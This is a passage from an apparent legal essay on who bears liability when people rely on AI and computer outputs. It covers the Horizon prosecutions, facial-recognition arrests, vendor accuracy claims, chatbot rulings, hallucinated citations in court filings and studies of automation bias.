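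Tax authorities now offer chatbots themselves, which makes penalties harder to justify. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that incorrect answers from the IRS's chat services could lead people to file incorrect returns. Customer service agents at California's tax department began using generative AI in August 2025, and Hollingsworth (2025) asks in *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* whether taxpayers will face penalties if they follow its bad advice. Section 6404(f) of the federal tax code requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its own erroneous written advice, but only if an "officer or employee" gave the advice in reply to a specific written request. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as an employee, or as a "person" under Delaware law.

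### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts used to require evidence that a computer was working. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault could not have affected the document's contents. This was not very demanding in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective who was not a computer expert vouch for the computerised tills.

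In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000. The Commission thought that modern networks were becoming too complex for anyone to certify, and that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by entering wrong data. The Tax Court takes much the same view of errors made with TurboTax.

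An older common law rule filled the gap. Judges had long presumed that traffic lights and breath-testing machines were in working order. They now presumed that a computer "was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary", in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The presumption is rebuttable. A defendant only has to raise some real evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable, but a defendant can't easily find that evidence when the computer belongs to someone else.

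### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was the accounting system that the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. The computer company Fujitsu supplied and maintained it. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to cover the shortfalls that Horizon showed, and the Post Office's own lawyers prosecuted many who could not. Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900.

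The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, of stealing about £75,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data, and her expert suggested faults that might explain the shortfall but had little material to test them with. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2010 a jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Three years later a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known about bugs in Horizon but left them out of his evidence in other prosecutions.

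The presumption allowed the Post Office to treat a shortfall on the screen as missing money. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge and prison. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred, although in a criminal trial the prosecution should have to prove the loss.

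By then a civil court had examined the system in a case brought against the Post Office by about 550 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the technical questions in what is known as the Horizon Issues judgment. He found that bugs had created false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He described the original version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, as "not remotely robust", and found that its replacement was better but still had significant bugs.

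Fujitsu had known about many of these problems and kept a Known Error Log, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing earlier in the litigation. One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, had affected branches for years before Fujitsu fixed it in 2006. Fraser called the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was sound "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete data in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied for years.

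A presumption of reliability removes the reason to produce test evidence, which disadvantages the party without access to the system. The Post Office could win without showing anyone the error log, which Misra needed and could not get. The Post Office also had little reason to investigate for itself, since thorough testing could only have weakened its prosecutions.

The presumption was only partly to blame for the scandal. The Post Office had a separate duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Section 69 might not have saved Misra, because the Post Office could have called someone from Fujitsu to say that Horizon was working properly. The presumption still mattered because it left defendants to bear the consequences when the Post Office failed to disclose evidence.

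The government's call for evidence on changing the presumption closed on 15 April 2025. The government does not appear to have published a response. The Starmer government, which issued the call, left office in 2026, and the presumption apparently still stands.

Restoring section 69 might not be enough for AI. The PROBabLE Futures submission (2025) calls both the old section and the presumption that followed it outdated, because police now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. Asking whether the computer was operating properly makes sense for an accounting program, which should add up correctly every time. A system that estimates likelihoods can operate exactly as its developer intended and still be wrong in a known share of cases. A court would need to know the error rate for inputs like the one in dispute.

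### Police reliance on facial recognition

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. They had sent a blurry still from the shop's security video for a facial recognition search, which returned his old driving licence photograph as a possible match. A detective then showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included this one. She picked Williams, but she had seen the thief only in the same video.

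Facial recognition software of this kind ranks the faces in a database by how closely they resemble the image. If the thief's photograph is not in the database, the system can still return an innocent man who looks like him. A witness who then sees that man in a line-up with five others chosen less carefully is quite likely to pick him. The identification adds much less independent evidence than it seems to, because it partly repeats the software's error.

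American police need probable cause to make an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of binding rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result.
- They may not hold a photo line-up on the strength of a match alone, and need independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime first.
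- The city must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- It must audit the cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The restriction on line-ups is probably the most valuable term, because a ban on arrests based "solely" on a match would not have protected Williams, whose arrest rested on both a match and a witness.

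A settlement binds only the parties, and few courts have ruled on whether a match can establish probable cause. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a New York judge wrote that facial recognition could help police find suspects but that its results were not admissible at trial. The Kentucky ruling in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case goes further by requiring corroboration for an arrest. But the judge ruled at an early stage, when the court must assume that the claimant's allegations are true, and did not say how much corroboration is enough. If a court accepts a line-up like the one in Detroit as corroboration, the requirement would be very easy to meet.

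Two appeal decisions show how much depends on access to the system. Willie Lynch was convicted of selling cocaine in Florida after a facial recognition search matched him to a photograph that an undercover officer had taken on a phone. He complained that the prosecution had never given him the other faces the search returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), the appeal court rejected the complaint because he couldn't show that any of those people resembled the man in the photograph, although he could hardly have shown this without seeing their faces.

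A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite approach in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), drawing on an earlier dispute about DNA software. Francisco Arteaga was accused of robbing a shop, and New York police had supplied the match. The court ordered the prosecution to disclose which program had produced the match, how the program worked, its error rates and the database it had searched. Prosecutors who expect such an order have a reason to get the error rates from the vendor before relying on a match, a reason that prosecutors in Florida would not have had after *Lynch*.

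## Relying on what the vendor says

Even when a court orders prosecutors to disclose an error rate, as in *Arteaga*, the figure usually comes from the vendor, which wants to sell the product. Most deployers also depend on the vendor's claims. A hospital or a chain of shops buys an AI system based on a brochure, a demonstration and a contract, and has to decide how much of these to believe.

### The Uniform Guidelines on hiring tests

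American employment law addresses reliance on vendors unusually directly. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), it has also covered disparate impact, where a hiring test treats everyone alike but screens out one group much more often, and the employer cannot justify using it. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how employers should justify such tests.

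The Guidelines include a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. If screening software passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, and the agencies generally treat anything below 80% as a warning. The employer then needs validation evidence showing that scores correlate with performance at work, that the test samples the work itself (a typing test for a typist), or that the test measures a trait the job requires.

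The employer cannot substitute the seller's word for this evidence. *No assumption of validity* (2000), in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes a test's general reputation, data on how often other employers use it, "all forms of promotional literature", and the testimonials and credentials of sellers and consultants. However, another part of the Guidelines lets employers use a test publisher's study instead of running their own if the study meets the technical standards and the people studied did substantially the same work. A vendor's validation study of call-centre staff would therefore be of little use to a hospital hiring nurses.

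The federal government is now withdrawing these rules. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unlawful, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argued that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, that hiring tests are presumptively job-related, and that an employer needs only a rational business reason for using one. It also objected to the paperwork, which includes 34 "essential" items for a study that correlates test scores with job performance. That objection is reasonable for a small employer. But the rational-reason standard is so easy to meet that an employer might satisfy it with little more than the vendor's sales pitch.

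Several agencies have acted on this view. The Office of Personnel Management has removed the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. The Labor Department dropped the regulations that contained its copy, effective 26 October, HR Daily Advisor reports. The EEOC planned to issue its own final rescission in November, to take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have published it, so its version of the Guidelines apparently still stands.

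Rescission would not end employers' liability, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Applicants and state agencies could still sue, and employers would still have to prove that a challenged test was job-related and consistent with business necessity, but they would no longer have the official method for proving it. Ogletree Deakins says it is unclear whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' principles. They probably will for some time, since the Supreme Court measured an employer's validation study against earlier EEOC guidelines as far back as 1975.

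### Rite Aid, Pieces and Workado

Outside employment law, most of the evidence on vendors' claims comes from settlements with consumer protection authorities. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some shops to spot people staff had previously suspected of shoplifting. After an alert, employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

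The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in December 2023 that many of the matches were false. The system flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country, and false matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before or after deploying it, or asked either of its two vendors for test results. The FTC pointed out that the first vendor's contract stated in capital letters that the vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability of the product".

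So Rite Aid could not even complain that a vendor had misled it. The disclaimer was a warning sign, and so were the alerts, since one shoplifter is unlikely to visit dozens of shops thousands of miles apart. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology, and no court ruled on the allegations. According to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023), the company disputed them and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended more than three years earlier.

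Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas's attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Under a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing, but agreed either to explain what any such figure means and how it is calculated, or to have an independent auditor check its claims. The attorney general did not publish an alternative figure, so the true rate remains unknown.

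A hospital could have used some arithmetic to work out what to ask. If a tester checks *n* summaries and finds no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/*n*. Getting that limit down to 1 in 100,000 requires checking 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of work. A vendor could use another AI model to do the checking, but then the hospital needs to know how often that model misses an error. It also needs to know who decides which errors are "severe".

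Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In its case against the company, the FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. A magazine editor who relied on the advertised figure would have expected about two mistakes in 100 articles, but at the tested rate would get about 47, slightly fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

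The FTC attributed the gap to the model's training. Workado had told customers it had trained the model on varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained it to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure may therefore have been less misleading for an academic journal than for the magazine editor. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

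Neither authority had to prove that a particular customer's reliance was reasonable. The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, whether or not anyone relied on it. A hospital that sued Pieces for negligent misrepresentation would have to prove that it relied on the company's claims and that its reliance was reasonable. A court might expect the hospital to have compared a sample of summaries with the patients' records, a kind of check that ordinary consumers usually can't make.

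### The NHS trust and the defective tool

A hospital may be liable to a patient even if it tested the software properly and chose the vendor with care, because some duties are non-delegable. These duties stay with the person who owes them, even if they engage someone else to perform them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left non-delegable duties out of its draft statement on AI harms but, as Mills & Reeve note, added them to the final version in July 2026.

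*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England. The trust buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients, and a defect in the tool harms one of them. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust took on. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

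Non-delegable duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, take the defining features of these duties from *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court limited these duties to people who depend on the defendant's care, such as pupils, patients and prisoners, and to functions the defendant itself had undertaken to perform. The contractor must also have been negligent. If the developer in the Taskforce's example took proper care and no reasonable test would have found the defect, the patient may have no claim under this rule.

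The trust could also use an older case, *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), in which a chip of metal from a defective tool blinded a worker in one eye. The House of Lords held that the employer had done enough by buying the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed the result in 1969, but only for employees. A trust could argue that diagnostic software is equipment it bought rather than a function it delegated. The Taskforce's position is more convincing for software that reads scans unaided than for software that highlights areas for a radiologist to examine.

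A trust that has to compensate a patient can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. It must show that the developer is liable for the same damage, and the court then divides the cost according to each party's responsibility. The Taskforce thinks that the developer of a specialised medical tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. It thinks a duty is less likely for the developer of a general-purpose model that someone else adapted in a way nobody foresaw.

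The contract between the trust and the developer can limit how much the trust can recover. Suppose the patient receives £600,000 and the court considers the developer three-quarters responsible. The trust would normally recover £450,000 from the developer. But if the licence validly caps the developer's liability at the annual fee of £50,000, the trust recovers only that and pays the remaining £550,000 itself. The trust's test records did not protect it from the patient's claim, but they matter in its dispute with the developer because a court may well assign a larger share of responsibility to a trust that never tested the tool.

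### Suing the vendor directly

Vendors often argue in their defence that the customer made the final decision. *Mobley v. Workday* may show how much that defence protects a vendor whose software makes or shapes the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that he does not allege that Workday was his prospective employer.

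He has so far succeeded in arguing that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the claim to proceed because he had alleged that employers delegated rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring, to Workday's software. One rejection had reached him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The judge's reasoning would not make every software company an agent. For example, an employer that sorts applicants with a spreadsheet has not delegated anything to the spreadsheet's seller.

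In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age discrimination claims together. The group could be enormous. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period.

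Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeal courts have taken that view, but their decisions do not bind a judge in California, and Judge Lin disagreed with them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and operates the software from its headquarters there. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that she had refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends. That appears to be the latest significant ruling, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

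The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Justice Department's opinion on the Uniform Guidelines does not cover his age claim, because the department's lawyers said they were not addressing age discrimination.

If Mobley wins against Workday, employers that use its software may be no safer from liability. A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent, so an employer that honestly believed Workday's assurances about fairness would still have to justify how the software selected people. Those assurances might support a claim for reimbursement from Workday, but they would do little to defend the employer against the applicant's claim.

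### Two rulings on chatbots

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a member of the public won a case against a company whose chatbot he had relied on. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy.

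A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. The result might have been different in the North Carolina courts, which insist on an independent investigation, since Moffatt only had to click on the link. The ruling does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is sensible where a company invites customers to ask its chatbot about its own prices.

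In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case decided in Georgia, the reliance in question was that of Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, rather than the claimant's. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT's summary included the false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI.

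Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly on the ground that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, and OpenAI warned users that the system could be wrong. Riehl also had information about the real case. He confirmed within about 90 minutes that the accusation was untrue, and never published it.

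The judge also found no evidence of negligence. OpenAI had shown that it worked to reduce errors and warned users about those that remained. Walters had not identified any precaution OpenAI omitted that a reasonable developer would have taken. The judge refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as careless in itself. Walters also failed to show any recoverable damages.

The results differ largely because of what each reader knew and the source of the information. Moffatt was a customer asking an airline about its own fares, while Riehl was an experienced writer using a general-purpose tool that had just returned a message saying it couldn't read the document. The companies also defended themselves differently. OpenAI described its precautions, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used.

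English courts might draw a similar line. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects them to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. They are less likely to do so if the business clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it. But the business may still be making implied claims about how it developed and tested the tool, so a disclaimer about individual answers would not necessarily protect a business that had done no testing.

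### Disclaimers and indemnities

A disclaimer is a statement that a company does not vouch for something, and it tends to leave any loss with the customer. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss, so a vendor that indemnifies a deployer takes on some of the deployer's risk. Insurance moves the risk to an insurer. None of these affects how often the software is wrong. If a dosing system makes a dangerous suggestion once in 2,000 cases, it will keep doing so at the same rate regardless of who bears the loss.

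Disclaimers also have legal limits. In English law, a business cannot exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, so an NHS trust cannot avoid a patient's claim by putting up a notice about AI errors. Commercial customers have less protection. A company that builds a product on another developer's model can end up in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", because its customers may insist on promises that the model's developer refuses to give.

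A general warning that AI can make mistakes gives users little guidance, because it accompanies correct answers as well as wrong ones. ChatGPT's reply to Riehl that it could not open the link was much more useful. A deployer could similarly tell users that its system has not been tested on children's scans, or that it performs badly on handwritten notes. To write such a warning, someone first has to find out where the system fails.

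An indemnity can be some evidence of quality, though weak, because a solvent vendor that promises to pay for every error has a strong reason to find out how many errors to expect. The same promise from a start-up with few assets is weaker evidence, because the start-up has little to lose by making it. Many indemnities are also capped, or exclude losses that arise when the customer ignores the instructions. A deployer with a generous indemnity may test less because it expects the vendor to pay, and the vendor may then blame the loss on the deployer's failure to test.

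Other contract terms do help produce evidence. A deployer can ask for the vendor's test reports and error definitions, notice before the model changes, and permission to run its own tests. Bank regulators have long expected banks to seek this kind of information about models they buy. A general accuracy figure may not cover sycophancy, so a deployer worried about it has to ask for sycophancy test results.

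## Checking each output before using it

A system that did well in its vendor's tests will still get some answers wrong, so anyone who relies on it has to decide how closely to check each answer. Judges have ruled on how much checking is required most often in cases about lawyers. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, an error researchers call hallucination, and since 2023 lawyers have repeatedly cited invented cases in court.

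Most of these rulings concern professional discipline, so nobody has to show that the false citation caused a loss. But the test is close to the one for negligence. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Judges apply this standard objectively, so a lawyer who honestly believed a case was real can still breach it.

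### The excuses and why they failed

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research said he hadn't understood how the tool worked and had trusted it to be correct, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026). He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes, but this was a weak check because both answers came from the same source. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. Appeal courts now repeat the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

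The leading English decision, *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with lawyers from two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases. She denied using AI and said she had copied one of them from a list she kept. The judges did not believe her. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research.

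The judges held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database, before advising a client or addressing a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work. Managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical measures to ensure that lawyers meet this duty, and courts will ask whether those measures were taken.

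The excuses had become more elaborate by June 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi decided *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. The lawyers on both sides of this dispute over legal fees had cited invented cases, and the court's *Sanctions Order* goes through the explanations of all four.

The plaintiff's lead lawyer had been using an AI drafting program for about six months. She said she didn't know that AI could invent cases, or even what a hallucinated case was. The judge did not believe her, and the regional appeal court had recently ruled that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse. Two months after apologising at the hearing, she filed two more documents that cited invented authorities in a bankruptcy court.

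The city's lead lawyer had avoided general-purpose chatbots and used software built for legal research. But the software was designed for the states where her firm usually practised, and the judge found that she knew Mississippi was not one of them. Her firm also had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output independently. She argued that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama ruling that called the same coincidence a "stroke of pure luck".

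Each side also had a local lawyer who had signed the filings without checking them and had not known that a colleague was using AI. Neither offered this as an excuse. The judge found that they had been careless but had not acted in bad faith, fined them $1,000 each and removed them from the case. The two lead lawyers had to pay $2,500 and $3,500, and cannot appear in that court for two years.

The firm's policy made things worse for the city's lead lawyer because it showed that she knew what she was supposed to do. In the Alabama case, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the firm also had internal rules on AI. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* concludes that such rules offer no protection when individual lawyers ignore them. But the judge in *Johnson* did not sanction the firm itself, so a policy may still help the organisation that wrote it.

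### Cork v Smith

The fullest record of someone failing to check an AI system's output comes from an English insolvency case that should not have needed a hearing. An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and lawyers at Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer his cases and release him from liability. The judge asked what power he had to release a liquidator. Mullen (2026) describes what happened next in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, using 59 pages of transcripts from the law firm's AI tool.

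A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, put the question to the tool. The tool produced a rule 12.37(5) that expressly allowed the court to order a release. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply. The invented version read like genuine legislation, but it came with a warning that the wording might be inexact and that the solicitor should verify it on the government's website.

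Similar warnings followed over the next ten days. The last, at 2.42 pm on 30 March, recommended taking "the few minutes" needed to check. The solicitor sent the letter to the court nine minutes later, apparently without checking. The invented text no longer had quotation marks, but it was still in italics after the words "provides as follows".

When the judge could not find the rule, the firm replied that the wording summarized several provisions and was not a quotation. He could not accept this because the first letter had presented the text as the rule itself. The transcripts show how the excuse developed. After Lawyer A pasted in the real rule, the tool's output correctly stated that the quoted wording did not exist and advised admitting this to the court. Lawyer A then asked for an explanation of why the rule had been relevant, and the tool drafted one.

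The two supervisors, a senior associate and a partner, said they had not known AI was involved. The partner had assumed the quotation was accurate. The senior associate had only skimmed the letter because the partner had already approved it. The judge accepted that neither intended to mislead him, but either could have found the error by looking up the rule. He criticised both publicly and left any further penalty to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had reported itself. He added that if the second letter had been truthful and included an apology, he might have taken no further action beyond making sure the clients did not bear the cost.

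Two experienced lawyers had nominally reviewed the letter, but each assumed that someone else had checked the law. A deployer that counts approvals as evidence of human review could have the same problem, since a second approval adds little if the second reviewer assumes that the first one checked the output.

The same duty probably extends well beyond lawyers. Menzies (2026), in *AI in practice*, tells Scottish chartered accountants to check every statutory provision, case or regulatory requirement from an AI system against an authoritative source.

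### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

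A separate British tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, including suspected as well as confirmed ones. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England recently cited a nonexistent case, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

The number of cases is now falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November and was on course for about 200, although decisions may take time to reach the database. He mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts.

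That may be right about invented cases. But the database can include only errors that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about, and citing a case that doesn't exist is about the easiest legal error to notice.

### What the professional rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the national baseline for lawyers in the United States, though it is advice on professional ethics rather than law. Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. Less checking is needed if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*).

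The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who must summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer first checks the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts themselves and finds them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the others. This is one of the few places where a professional rule lets validation replace some human review.

The opinion does not specify how large the smaller set should be. By the rule of thumb that applied to Pieces's hallucination rate, 20 accurate summaries would be compatible with an error rate of up to 15%. The lawyer would need about 300 summaries, all accurate, to lower that limit to 1%. The result also applies only to similar contracts and the same version of the tool.

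The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit has held that a lawyer should have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing, according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) reports that guidance from the California bar also requires lawyers to confirm AI output through reliable sources.

New York's court system adopted a policy called Part 161 in March 2026, effective 1 June. It permits AI and includes a model rule that individual judges can adopt. Under that rule, people who use AI must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, "carefully review" the filing and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. Their signature certifies that they have done so. The rule applies equally to people without lawyers, who are the least likely to know how to check a citation or to have a subscription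 to a legal database.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce approached the question through negligence in its July 2026 statement, which also accepts that failing to use AI can be negligent. As reported in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the Taskforce lists several ways in which professionals could fall short when they do use it:

- They could fail to investigate a system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider.
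- They could fail to make sure that somebody has tested it enough for the task they have in mind.
- They could fail to oversee its outputs, which the Taskforce thinks is "likely to be found negligent".

Opinion 512 lets lawyers check an AI system's outputs less if they have tested the system more, while the Taskforce seems to expect both testing and checking. The difference may be small in practice, because "oversight" could include checking a sample. But an English professional would be unwise to assume that good test results make it safe to stop checking outputs.

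### Errors a reviewer can see and errors a reviewer cannot

All these rules assume that a careful reviewer will find any mistakes. Williams divides mistakes in AI-drafted legal documents into errors of commission, which are visible in the text, and errors of omission, which are not. An invented case is an error of commission. If the draft leaves out a binding decision or an important fact, the reviewer can't tell from the text that it is missing.

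Hicks lists four kinds of error, which get steadily harder to find:

| What is wrong | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look it up, which is free |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Read the case |
| A later court overturned the case | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| The draft gives away or drops a good argument | Know the client and the dispute |

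The last kind still affects the best systems. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

Such mistakes may matter more in negligence than in disciplinary cases. In a Law Gazette article, the London solicitor Cécile Perrault expects future claims to arise more often from summaries that leave out an important qualification, or from assumptions that nobody challenged, than from invented cases. Either can lose a client money, and the supervisor has no reason to worry because the text is polished.

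Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot satisfy the duty even in principle, because the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This is mostly right but a little too strong, since a specialist may notice at once that a draft ignores the leading case, and a reviewer can run one independent search without repeating all the research. These methods work best for lawyers who already know the field. They work much less well for a junior solicitor who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar rule, or for a supervisor who has never worked on that kind of case.

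### Automation bias

Reviewers also miss errors they could have seen. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. The clearest experiments of this have involved doctors.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

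*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a later trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult ChatGPT advice into which the researchers had put errors on three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. All the doctors had received training in AI, so training did not remove the problem, but the trial could not show whether training helped because it had no untrained group.

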